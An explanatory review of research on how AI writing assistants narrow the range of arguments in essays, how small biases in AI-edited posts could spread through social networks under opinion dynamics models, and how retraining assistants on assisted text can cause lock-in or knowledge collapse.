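*Argument Collapse*, by Kim and colleagues, compares arguments directly. The human essays came from 195 debates in the *New York Times* feature Room for Debate and 61 forums in *Boston Review*. In each debate or forum, several invited writers answered the same question. The 1,039 *Times* essays had a median length of 352 words, and the 448 *Boston Review* responses had a median of 1,150.

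The researchers then had five recent models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, write 23,381 essays on the same questions. In the basic version, a model saw only the question. In the second, it had to write a set of essays as different from one another as possible. In the third, it received one human contributor's main argument, tone and anonymized biography.

A Gemini model extracted the main argument and the supporting arguments from each essay. It then compared arguments from the same debate in pairs and labeled each pair as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels counted as a match. Two team members checked 100 pairs of main arguments for matches, and each agreed with the model on 93 of them.

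The unique rate is the share of a group's arguments that match no other argument in the group. Suppose five people write letters about charging drivers to enter the city centre. Two argue that the charge would clean the air, one that it would hurt shops, one that it would speed up buses and one that it would be unfair to night-shift workers. Three of the five arguments have no match, so the unique rate is 60%.

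The unique rate depends on how many essays are compared, because a larger group offers more chances for a match. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate the rate they would expect if they drew the same number of arguments, *m*, from each group. If a group has *n* arguments and one of them has *d* matches, the chance that a sample containing that argument contains none of its matches is C(*n* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) / C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The unique rate is the average of this chance over all the group's arguments.

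The two clean-air letters match each other, so in a sample of three letters, each has a C(3, 2) / C(4, 2), or 0.5, chance of being unique. The other three letters are always unique, so the average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5, or 80%. The table shows how the rate varies with the mix of arguments.

| Main arguments in the five letters | Different arguments | Unique rate, all five | Unique rate, samples of three |
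|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Two on clean air, three others | 4 | 60% | 80% |
| Two on clean air, two on shops, one on buses | 3 | 20% | 60% |
| Four on clean air, one on buses | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| All on clean air | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The third and fourth rows have the same unique rate across all five letters, although the third contains more variety. A low rate means most arguments appear more than once, which can happen even when a group makes several different arguments.

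### What the models left out

In the *Times* debates, about two in three of the main arguments written by people were unique, compared with about one in thirty of those written by models that saw only the question. The gap was smaller in *Boston Review* but still large.

| Arguments compared | Human unique rate | AI unique rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
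| Main arguments, six recent *Boston Review* forums | 84.0% | 35.6% |
| Supporting arguments, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

One debate question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The typical answer from all five models was that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop trying to make everything sterile. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar. Others wrote about the need for more hand washing, the influence of advertising and the meaning of religious purification.

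To get the 3.4% figure, Kim and colleagues had each of five models answer every question several times, then picked one representative argument per model. The figure therefore measures how often the models' typical answers differ, and leaves out any unusual ones. A thousand people who asked the same model the same question would probably receive somewhat more variety than this suggests. But each of them would most likely get a typical answer, and switching to another company's model would rarely change it.

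The models might also have memorized some of the older debates. The six recent forums provide a check, since at least some appeared after three of the models finished training. The AI unique rate was higher in those forums than in the full set, but less than half the human rate.

Asking models to write several essays that differed as much as possible raised their unique rates considerably, to between 45% for the OpenAI model and 82% for Gemini. The human rate in this comparison was 61.9%, slightly lower than before because it included all the writers in each debate.

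But a model can produce many different arguments and still miss many of the ones people make. A typical model produced only about half of the distinct human main arguments, and Gemini, despite its high unique rate, produced only 55%. All five models together produced 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those made by a single person. They tended to miss specific examples and narrow proposals. About half of the models' arguments matched nothing the invited writers had said, though some of these may be good arguments that the writers did not think of.

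Training may make models more likely to use common arguments, as the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT suggests. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two reward models, which score answers and can guide a model's training. The evaluators rated essays with a shared argument above essays with a unique one in 59% to 75% of debates, depending on the evaluator and on whether people or models had written the essays. The lowest of these results could be due to chance.

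### Different writers, the same supporting reasons

People who use a writing assistant often know which side they are on, so the supporting arguments may matter more than the main ones. To study them, Kim and colleagues selected 16 *Times* debates in which several people and all five models had made the same main argument. In the human essays, 41.0% of the supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% in the AI essays. Asking the models for variety raised their share to 22.9%.

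The size of the gap depends on what counts as a match. Under a stricter standard that counts only equivalent arguments, 94.9% of the human supporting arguments were unique, compared with 60.6% of the AI ones. By that standard, the models mostly gave related reasons rather than identical ones.

People also tended to use more specific arguments, such as the failure of flood protection during Hurricane Sandy or the need for bicycle lanes physically separated from cars. The models more often relied on broad policy principles and phrases such as "research indicates". The models' essays were also more alike in structure. In the *Times* debates, a supporting paragraph was followed directly by a proposal 29.4% of the time in the AI essays and 12.3% of the time in the human ones.

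The third version of the task, in which a model wrote on behalf of a particular contributor, comes closest to several people using the same assistant. When one model wrote for different contributors who shared a main argument, an average of 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique. Telling the model about the contributor's background and tone restored only some of the variety. But the model did not see the contributor's reasons, so the result applies best to people who give an assistant their position and let it supply the reasons.

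### What changes when people write with the model

When people write with a model, it produces only part of the text, so their essays should converge less than essays written entirely by AI. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, writing with InstructGPT reduced the share of distinct key points by 6.4 percentage points, much less than the gap between human and AI essays in *Argument Collapse*. The two studies counted arguments differently, and newer models may narrow essays more than InstructGPT did. But Padmakumar and He had the same pool of writers work with and without a model, so their comparison doesn't depend on how varied a group of invited writers is.

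Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, measured how far ideas fall outside the groups that most ideas belong to. People who thought of unusual uses for a fork alone scored 0.385 standardized units higher than those who worked with GPT-4. In a task about uses for a brick, people working alone scored 1.514 units higher than a pool of 66 models. The comparison is rough because the objects and models differed, and the researchers recruited the GPT-4 users separately instead of assigning them at random. Still, it fits the idea that working with AI narrows ideas less than leaving the task to AI.

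AI edits to finished texts can make them more alike in some features and less alike in others. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model make three kinds of revisions to 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the U.S. Electoral College. Another model then scored the structure of every essay. The revisions removed 70% to 78% of the variance in how well the essays held together, but made the essays differ more in how many perspectives they included. Specific instructions, such as to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments, also made the essays vary more in depth of argument.

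These scores describe how an essay argues, so two essays with three perspectives each would get similar scores even if they had no perspective in common. The study by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which models moved student essays about self-driving cars in a common direction, also leaves open whether the essays' arguments became more alike. A shared shift can leave the essays as different from one another as before.

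Not all experiments have found a loss of variety. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which people who saw many AI-generated examples produced a more diverse set of ideas as a group. Whether an assistant widens or narrows a debate may depend on whether it shows different people different examples or gives everyone its most typical answer.

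### Do similar essays mean similar opinions?

The essays in *Argument Collapse* cannot show that anyone's opinion has changed, because models wrote the AI essays without a person's draft. The invited writers also probably vary more than the public does, because editors organizing a debate have good reason to choose people who disagree and have different expertise. A thousand ordinary letters about the same question would probably repeat one another much more than five invited essays do. Assistants therefore probably reduce variety by less than the gap between 65.3% and 3.4%.

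People's texts may become more alike without their beliefs doing the same. One person might oppose the charge on drivers because it would hurt a family shop, and another because they distrust the council. If both ask an assistant for a letter against the charge, they may send the same three paragraphs about fairness and public transport. Each would still have their own reason for opposing the charge, and both would still vote against it. Similarly, in the essays about favorite foods, someone who accepts a suggestion to write about sushi may still prefer biryani.

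Writers could still come to believe the reasons an assistant gives them, and if millions of people received the same reasons, some might forget their own. Slanted suggestions did change reported opinions in the experiments on latent persuasion, but those experiments measured whether people moved towards one side, not whether their reasons became more alike. None of the studies of homogenized writing described here provides evidence that people's beliefs became less varied.

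The British experiment by Röttger and colleagues is a good starting point for testing this. About 45 people wrote about each proposition, and they listed their own reasons before an AI wrote anything. Researchers could calculate the unique rate for the listed reasons, the paragraphs people wrote alone and the edited AI paragraphs. The human baseline would be fairer because the writers were not chosen for their differing views. A new experiment could then ask people for their reasons again weeks later. If assistants make people's beliefs more alike, the reasons of people who wrote with AI should have converged more than those of people who wrote alone.

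Less varied texts can matter even if nobody's beliefs change. If a council receives 500 letters giving the same three reasons, it may learn how many people oppose the charge but not that night-shift workers have no bus home. The models were most likely to miss arguments that only one writer made, and this could be one of them.

### When convergence is useful

Some differences between texts are not worth keeping. In the applications that Isley and colleagues studied, essay quality rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially among international applicants. Most of the improvement was in grammar, style and clarity. This kind of convergence helps people who struggle with English when they write to a council, because a clear letter is more likely to be understood. In admissions, it also makes the essay a less reliable guide to how well the applicant writes without help.

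Shared facts can improve a debate too. If an assistant corrects the same wrong figure in a hundred letters about the charge, the letters become more alike and their readers are better informed. People with the same facts can still draw different conclusions. The similarity becomes a problem if the assistant repeats one error in every letter, or always selects the facts that favor one side.

AI might also leave out unusual arguments because they are bad. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that a distinctive argument isn't necessarily a better one. Moon, Johnson and colleagues tested a version of the idea on admissions essays, ideas for unusual uses of objects, and advice about a personal dilemma. Human responses that were less like AI's were as good as or better than the others on all nine measures, including ratings of originality and quality and the essay writers' later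 college grades. The largest difference was in the essays' creativity, as scored by a model trained on experts' ratings.

All the essays came from students who had been admitted and enrolled, so the weakest essays had probably been filtered out. None of the tasks involved arguing about a public question, where an unusual claim may simply be false. Despite these limits, the results make it unlikely that AI narrows the range of ideas only by removing poor ones.

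Writers who think before they ask an assistant for help may be able to gain clarity without losing their own reasons. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which people who came up with ideas on their own before using a model had more original ideas than people who had the model from the start. A writer who has already listed their reasons can also tell whether the assistant has left one out.

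## How could a small bias in edited posts grow across a social network?

An edited post can influence people who never read it. If the post makes a reader slightly more favorable to a policy, the reader's own posts become slightly more favorable too, and an assistant may shift those further in the same direction before anyone sees them. These shifts could add up or fade out, depending on how much weight people give to others' opinions. Researchers study this with opinion dynamics models, which describe mathematically how people's opinions change as they hear one another's.

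### People who listen but keep their own view

The oldest models of this kind, from the 1950s to the 1970s, treat opinion formation as repeated averaging. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with an average of the opinions around them, and a well-connected group usually reaches complete agreement. *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) described a more general process that also allows for lasting disagreement. Sociologists had long argued over whether groups mainly produce conformity or conflict, and the paper showed that the same process can produce either.

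In each round of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and what they hear from others. The weight on the original opinion, *λ* (lambda), is the person's stubbornness. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (2019) describes the original opinion as the one a person would hold "in a social vacuum".

Suppose opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Someone starts at 0.2, has a stubbornness of 0.3 and hears friends whose opinions average 0.6. Their new opinion is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.48. If the friends stay at 0.6, the person stays at 0.48 in every later round, because each round uses their original opinion of 0.2. Someone with a stubbornness of 1 never changes their opinion, and if everyone's stubbornness is 0, the model becomes plain averaging.

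In symbols, the rule is:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *λ*ᵢ *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *λ*ᵢ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s opinion after *t* rounds, and *W*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of *i*'s attention that goes to person *j*, so each person's fractions add up to 1. Experiments support the model for small and medium-sized groups, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), but a platform with millions of users may work differently.

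### An unseen neighbor

Tsirtsis and colleagues added an assistant between writers and readers. Someone with opinion *x* publishes a text that expresses opinion *f*(*x*), and other people respond to the text. In the simplest version,

*f*(*x*) = *m* *x* + (1 − *m*) *ν*

where *ν* (nu) is the assistant's neutral point, the opinion it leaves unchanged. The number *m*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the edited text keeps on the writer's opinion. If *m* is 0.9 and *ν* is 0.7, an opponent at 0.2 publishes a text at 0.25, and a strong supporter at 0.9 publishes one at 0.88.

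Putting this formula into the Friedkin-Johnsen rule splits each person's new opinion into three parts. The original opinion has weight *λ*, other people's actual opinions have weight *m*(1 − *λ*), and the neutral point has weight (1 − *m*)(1 − *λ*). With a stubbornness *λ* of 0.3, the weights are 30%, 63% and 7%. This is equivalent to giving everyone one more neighbor whose opinion is always 0.7, which Tsirtsis and colleagues call an "invisible neighbor".

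In the Twitter network that the researchers used, the average user follows about 22 others. If a user paid equal attention to all of them, each would have a weight of just under 3%, so the assistant's weight of 7% would be more than that of two of them combined.

Nobody can change the unseen neighbor's opinion, which also makes it different from a human one. Out and Neumann (2025), in *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, proved that a single media source that never adapts its opinion has much more power over a network than one that does. An assistant could have a different effect if its developers retrained it on people's opinions. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, modeled a platform that is retrained this way and found that it can draw people towards one another, whereas the fixed assistant draws them towards its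 neutral point.

### When the bias grows and when it fades

A short formula gives the long-run change in average opinion under three simplifying assumptions: everyone uses the assistant, everyone is equally stubborn, and influence is balanced, meaning each person receives as much attention in total as they give. The last assumption holds for friends who influence each other equally, but not for a celebrity with millions of followers.

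Let *A* be the average original opinion and *X* the current average. The average in the next round is

*λA* + (1 − *λ*)(*mX* + (1 − *m*)*ν*)

Opinions have settled when this equals *X*. Solving for *X* and subtracting *A* gives the long-run shift:

*X* − *A* = [(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))] × (1 − *m*)(*ν* − *A*)

The last part, (1 − *m*)(*ν* − *A*), is the one-off bias, the average change the assistant would make if everyone published their original opinion once and nobody influenced anyone else. The fraction in front of it is the amplification factor. Without an assistant, *m* is 1 and the average stays at *A*.

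Suppose a town's average opinion on charging drivers to enter the city centre is 0.45, slightly against. With *m* at 0.9 and *ν* at 0.7, the one-off bias is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. If stubbornness is 0.3, the amplification factor is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.89, so the average eventually rises by about 0.047.

The shift builds up over several rounds. In the first, people read posts that are on average 0.025 more favorable than their writers' opinions and give them a weight of 70%, so the average opinion rises by 0.0175. In the second, people write from these more favorable opinions. The assistant keeps 90% of the change and readers again give the posts a weight of 70%, so the average rises by another 0.011, which is 63% of the first rise. Each later rise is 63% of the one before. The total shift exceeds the initial 0.025 bias in the second round and reaches 90% of its final size after five rounds.

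If people are more stubborn, the additions shrink too fast to make up for the weight readers keep on their original opinions. The table shows the results for the same assistant and town.

| Stubbornness | Amplification factor | Long-run shift | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.118 | 0.568 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.047 | 0.497 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.023 | 0.473 |
| 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.016 | 0.466 |
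| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.006 | 0.456 |

Tsirtsis and colleagues show that the network amplifies the bias whenever *m*(1 − *λ*) is greater than *λ*. For this assistant, that happens when stubbornness, *λ*, is below about 0.47. The network cannot amplify the bias of any assistant of this kind if people give at least half the weight to their original opinion.

A high amplification factor can come with a small shift. With a stubbornness of 0.3, an assistant that pulls texts 1% of the way to its neutral point has a factor of 2.28 but moves the town's average by just 0.006. One that pulls them halfway has a factor of 1.08 but moves the average by 0.135. The shift can't take the average past the neutral point.

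The formula also works, approximately, when only some people use the assistant, as long as their average opinion is the same as everyone else's. If a share *φ* (phi) of people use it, (1 − *m*) becomes *φ*(1 − *m*). The next table gives the changes in points out of 100. For *φ*, it uses the shares of AI-assisted text that the two studies described earlier found on national opinion pages and the web, and the 60% that the researchers used in their simulations.

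| Share of people using the assistant | One-off change in published opinion | Long-run shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.56% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 24% | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 60% | 1.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 100% | 2.5 points | 4.7 points |

At the level of AI use estimated for the web, amplification roughly doubles the change but leaves it small. A shift of 1.3 points could still decide a close referendum.

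### Does disagreement shrink?

One might also expect an assistant that pulls every text towards one point to make opinions more alike. The calculations below are not from Tsirtsis and colleagues, but they follow from the same equations. They apply only when the two people in every pair influence each other equally.

Suppose the town has two equally large camps, with average opinions of 0.25 and 0.65. How far the camps converge depends on how much they hear from each other. If a share *p* of what people hear comes from their own camp, then after everyone averages the opinions they hear, the share of the difference between the camps that remains is *μ* (mu) = 2*p* − 1. It is 0 if people listen to both camps equally, and 1 if they listen only to their own. In a more complicated network, this share is the eigenvalue for the difference between the camps.

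Each round, people keep a share *λ* of the original gap and add (1 − *λ*)*mμ* times the current gap. The gap therefore settles at this share of its original size:

*λ* / (1 − *m*(1 − *λ*)*μ*)

The table shows the result for a stubbornness of 0.3.

| Share heard from own camp | *μ* | Gap left without an assistant | Gap left with *m* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 46% | 44% |
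| 95% | 0.9 | 81% | 69% |

The assistant considerably narrows the gap between the two camps' opinions when people mostly hear their own camp, because it exposes both camps to the same hidden influence. It doesn't change the gap when people listen to both camps equally. Everyone then hears the same average, so the only remaining differences come from their original opinions, which the assistant doesn't affect.

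The pull also affects the camps unequally. If 95% of what each camp hears comes from its own side, opponents would settle at about 0.29 and supporters at about 0.61 without an assistant, compared with 0.36 and 0.64 with one. Opponents move three times as far as supporters because they start further from the neutral point.

Someone who judged the town by its posts would think the camps had converged even more than they had. The camps' opinions are 69% as far apart as they originally were, and the assistant narrows the gap by another tenth in the posts, to 62%.

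In other networks, people's influence on each other can increase the spread of opinions even without AI. *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2022) derives the conditions for this, which depend on who listens to whom and how easily each person changes their mind. For example, a network might have four moderates at 0.5 and two people who never change their minds, one at 0.1 and one at 0.9. If two of the moderates listen only to the person at 0.1 and the other two only to the person at 0.9, and the moderates' stubbornness is 0.3, they end up at 0.22 and 0.78. The standard deviation of the six opinions rises from 0.23 to 0.32.

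The assumption that *m* is less than 1 is also questionable. It means that edits move both strong supporters and strong opponents closer to the neutral point, but Röttger and colleagues found that British readers judged writers to be more extreme when AI had helped them. Edits that exaggerate each side's opinion would make *m* greater than 1, at least for opinions not already at the ends of the scale.

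Suppose an assistant moves every text 10% further from 0.5, so that *m* is 1.1. If people get 95% of what they hear from their own camp, the gap between the camps stays at 98% of its original size instead of falling to 81%. The average also moves, from 0.45 to about 0.435, even though the assistant treats both sides alike. Because opinion already leans slightly against the charge, the edits add a one-off bias of 0.005 in that direction, which the network triples. An assistant that only makes people sound surer could therefore strengthen whichever side is already ahead.

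### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the model without the simplifying assumptions. They used parts of three real social networks, with 4,039 users from Facebook, 81,306 from Twitter and 107,614 from Google Plus. Their main results come from the Twitter network, which had about 1.8 million follower connections.

The simulations used real connections between users, but the researchers assigned the opinions. They gave each user an original opinion near 0.75 with probability *κ* (kappa), and near 0.25 otherwise. They also varied stubbornness slightly from user to user. A random share of users then had Gemma 3 12B edit all their posts, while the others never used AI. Each simulation ran for 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated it 20 times.

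They used a curve based on the edits they had collected from Gemma, rather than a straight line. To predict a post's score after Gemma edited it, they averaged the scores of Gemma's edits to posts that had started with similar scores, giving the most weight to those with the closest starting scores.

In the main example, on abortion, 40% of users started out in favor and average stubbornness was 0.3, so the average original opinion was 0.45, as in the town. Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side. As more users had Gemma edit their posts, the long-run average moved towards "in favor", the direction of Gemma's bias. On the other topics too, a larger bias in Gemma's edits generally went with a larger shift in the same direction.

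The researchers then varied how stubborn users were and how their original opinions were split, with 60% of users relying on the assistant. In the most extreme case, the long-run shift on abortion was about nine times the one-off bias. Shifts were larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the assistant favored the smaller one.

For moderately stubborn people, with a stubbornness of 0.3, the formula gives a factor of at most 2.33, however weak the assistant's pull is. A factor of nine requires a stubbornness of 0.1 or less. The most extreme result must therefore come from people who are very easily influenced, from the shape of the curve, or from both. A high factor also doesn't necessarily mean a large shift, since it can occur just because the one-off bias is close to zero.

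The curve may also explain why evenly divided populations shifted most. In the formula, an even split has no special importance because the shift depends only on the distance between the average and the neutral point. But the researchers' main analysis of bias left out edits that reversed a post's position. If the curve came from the same selection, edited posts stay on their original side of 0.5, and those that started just above it often end up far above. A user whose opinion crosses from below 0.5 to above it would then suddenly sound much more in favor, and could move others in the same direction. Near the middle, such a curve has the same effect as an *m* well above 1. With a stubbornness of 0.3, an *m* above about 1.43 would make an even split unstable, and opinion would tip to one side.

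But a sharp jump in the middle of the curve would partly result from sorting all posts into two sides. Rerunning the simulations with a smoother curve would show how much of the amplification depends on the jump.

With the curved version of the assistant, some simulated users' opinions could keep changing indefinitely in the Twitter and Google Plus networks, where one user can follow another without being followed back. Opinions settled in the Facebook network, where all connections are mutual, and in all three networks when users were stubborn enough. The average opinion settled in every case, so some people could still be changing their minds even when the average is steady.

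In another version of the simulation, users became less stubborn when what they heard was further from their original opinion, and less likely to use the assistant when their own opinion was further from 0.5. The average opinion shifted more in the direction of the assistant's bias when AI use depended more strongly on opinion, even though people used the assistant less overall. This may be because firm opponents wrote their own posts, which the assistant would have made sound even firmer. The average shifted less when disagreement reduced stubbornness more quickly, possibly because users on the smaller side gave in to the majority before the assistant could help their side.

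Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* that small biases could accumulate across millions of interactions and "gradually" influence public opinion. The simulations support this accumulation but don't show how fast it would happen, because a round has no fixed length and could represent a day of posting or an election cycle.

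### What the model leaves out

It isn't clear whether the opinions that change in the model are ones people hold or only ones they express. In *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, each person has a private original opinion that never changes and a public one that responds to others. If the model works the same way, a shift of 0.047 would change what people say about the charge, but not necessarily how they vote.

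The model also ignores latent persuasion, since writers in it respond only to other people's edited posts and not to their own. If people gave their own edited text some of the weight they now give to other people's posts, the average would shift by exactly as much as before, because all the posts have the same average bias. If that weight came from their original opinion instead, stubbornness would fall, and a drop from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the long-run shift in the town from 0.047 to 0.071. The experiments with slanted assistants did not measure which of these happens.

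Readers in the model take every post at face value. If they recognized AI-edited posts and relied more on their original opinions, their stubbornness would in effect rise. An increase from 0.3 to 0.4 would cut the shift to 0.033. But readers can only discount AI help they notice. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, readers did not know about the AI help and found assisted paragraphs slightly more persuasive, an effect that would make the shift larger.

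Everyone who uses AI in the model also has the same assistant. If half the town used one with a neutral point of 0.7 and the other half used an equally strong one with a neutral point of 0.2, the two pulls would cancel and the average would stay at 0.45. The pulls cancel only if the assistants' biases differ, and current models have largely similar biases.

Rival assistants could also keep the camps apart if people chose one that shared their views. Suppose supporters of the charge used the assistant with the neutral point of 0.7, opponents used the other, and 95% of what people heard came from their own camp. Then 87% of the original gap would remain, compared with 81% without an assistant and 69% with a shared one. Out and Neumann studied a related case, in which two opposing media sources never change their opinions, and worked out the conditions under which these sources radicalize a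 network.

Finally, nobody's original opinion ever changes in the model, so the shift would fade if everyone in the town stopped using the assistant. It would shrink by 30% each round, leaving about a sixth after five rounds. In a real town, however, new residents and young people would form their first opinions on the charge partly from posts that an assistant had already edited. Those opinions could then be closer to the assistant's neutral point than their neighbors' original opinions were, and some of the shift could remain after people stopped using the assistant.

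## What happens when assistants are retrained on the writing they helped produce?

The assistant in the network model never changes, but developers regularly replace real ones. People adapt to an assistant, and the text they write with its help then trains the next one, which creates a loop.

Much of this text comes from the web. Visokay and colleagues found that the least-linked sites accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth in pages with AI text since late 2021. A developer could avoid some of the AI text by training mainly on widely linked sites, but would lose much of what small businesses, local groups and private individuals write.

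### Three ways to run an assistant

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modeled this loop for writing style, not opinion. They describe a style by how often a writer uses certain features, such as particular words or sentence structures. Each writer has a preferred style that never changes. Their conformity, *c*, is the weight they give to the assistant's style instead of their preferred one. In each round, writer *i* moves part of the way towards a mixture of the two:

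*y*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *α*ᵢ) *y*ᵢ(*t*) + *α*ᵢ [(1 − *c*ᵢ) *r*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ *q*ᵢ(*t*)]

Here *y*ᵢ is the writer's current style, *r*ᵢ the preferred style, *q*ᵢ the assistant's style and *α*ᵢ how fast the writer adapts. Writers influence one another only through the assistant.

With a fixed shared model, *q* is the same for everyone and stays the same. With a retrained shared model, the developer updates it on everyone's texts:

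*q*(*t* + 1) = *β* *q*(*t*) + (1 − *β*) *Y*(*t* + 1)

*Y* is the average style of the texts, and *β* (beta) is the weight of the old version in the new one. With personalized models, each writer has their own *q*ᵢ, and the update replaces *Y* with *ρ* *y*ᵢ + (1 − *ρ*) *Y*. The degree of personalization, *ρ* (rho), is 1 if the model learns only from its own user and 0 if it learns equally from everyone.

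In all three cases, each writer's style settles at (1 − *c*) *r* + *c* *q*, but the final value of *q* differs. Suppose one writer likes to end 20% of paragraphs with a summary sentence, another likes to end 80% that way, and the assistant starts at 90%. Both writers have a conformity of 0.5, and their texts count equally in training.

| Assistant | Assistant's final style | First writer | Second writer | Gap |
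|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Fixed, shared | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Retrained, shared | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Personalized, *ρ* = 0.5 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Personalized, *ρ* = 1 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Retraining leaves the gap at 0.30 but gradually removes the assistant's initial slant. The writers' preferences pull their texts away from 0.90, and each new version learns from those texts. If writers adapt completely in each round and developers train only on the latest texts, the assistant moves from 0.90 to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, approaching 0.50. The slant lasts longer when people conform more. If both writers copied the assistant, they would write at 0.90 and the next version would learn 0.90 again.

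The assistant ends up at the average preference only if everyone conforms equally. Otherwise, people who conform less have more influence on it. If the first writer's conformity is 0.8 and the second's is 0.2, the retrained assistant settles at 0.68, much closer to the second writer's preference. If the same happened with opinions, an assistant could pick up the views of its most stubborn users and pass them on to people who are easier to influence.

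Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers with varying preferences and conformity. They measured variety as the average difference between two writers' styles, where 0 means everyone writes alike. Variety fell from about 0.175 to 0.057 with a retrained shared model, but only to 0.171 with full personalization. It ended up higher with a fixed shared model than with a retrained one, largely because the writers differed in conformity. When they all conformed equally, the distances between writers were the same with either shared model.

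### When preferences change too

These results depend on people's preferences never changing. That is plausible for someone who has opposed the death penalty for decades, but less so for someone asked about a new charge on drivers. In the experiments on latent persuasion, a few minutes with a slanted assistant changed the opinions people reported.

An addition to the example, which is not in the paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose that in every round, each writer's preference moves a tenth of the way towards what they have just written. With the fixed assistant, both writers eventually prefer 0.90. If developers instead retrain the assistant only on the latest texts, both end up at about 0.54, so most of the slant still disappears. But the gap between their preferences now shrinks towards zero by 5% a round, halving about every 14 rounds. Retraining therefore preserves the average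 much better than the differences between people.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies beliefs that have no fixed anchor. Each person starts with an imperfect clue about some fact, then repeatedly averages what other people and an AI tell them. The AI's output is a weighted average of people's beliefs, and the developer keeps updating it. Everyone ends up with the same belief, which the researchers judge by its distance from the simple average of the original clues.

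One study found that if an AI updates slowly, some ways of weighting its training data improve on having no AI across a broad range of networks and patterns of use, but if it updates too quickly, none do. A fast-updating AI mostly repeats what people currently believe, which already gives too much weight to groups whose members mainly listen to one another. Using several local models, each trained on a community or topic it has good information about, avoids this by keeping one group's errors from spreading to the rest.

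### Lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that the loop could also make people increasingly sure of a false belief. In its mathematical model, people keep gathering their own evidence about an unknown quantity. An assistant combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which people treat as independent evidence even though it already includes their own earlier beliefs. They become more confident, the assistant learns from their updated beliefs, and everyone counts the same evidence again.

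Whether people can correct their early errors depends on the product of three numbers: the number of users, how much the assistant trusts each user, and how much each user trusts the assistant. A trust of 1 means considering the other's beliefs as reliable as one's own. If the product is at most 1, people eventually find the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so people can no longer correct their early errors. With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1.

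Having millions of users may not be enough to reach this threshold because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, trust tends to fall as a group grows. The result rules out convergence to the exact truth, but a "false" belief based on many people's early evidence could still be close to it.

The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, which played people who consulted an authority on questions such as whether population decline is good for young people. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. In one case, opinions started balanced around the middle of the scale and finished at about 0.9. Averaging alone would have left them near the middle, so the language model probably caused some of the shift.

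### Knowledge collapse

The loop could also remove rare ideas without making anyone more confident. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay for a sample from the whole distribution, buy a cheaper AI sample that leaves out the tails, or take no sample. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent samples.

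In the main version, the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which would be about 45% of a normal distribution. A new generation arrives every ten rounds and assumes that the knowledge it finds is all there is. The AI then cuts the tails off this narrower range. After nine generations, the distance between public knowledge and the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as samples from the full range, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price.

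Without new generations, some rare knowledge was still lost, but the loss did not keep growing. The loss was smaller when people quickly learned how valuable rare knowledge was, and minimal when the AI left out only what was more than two standard deviations from the mean. The severity therefore depends on how much AI leaves out, and the comparison of debate essays suggests that models leave out rare ideas.

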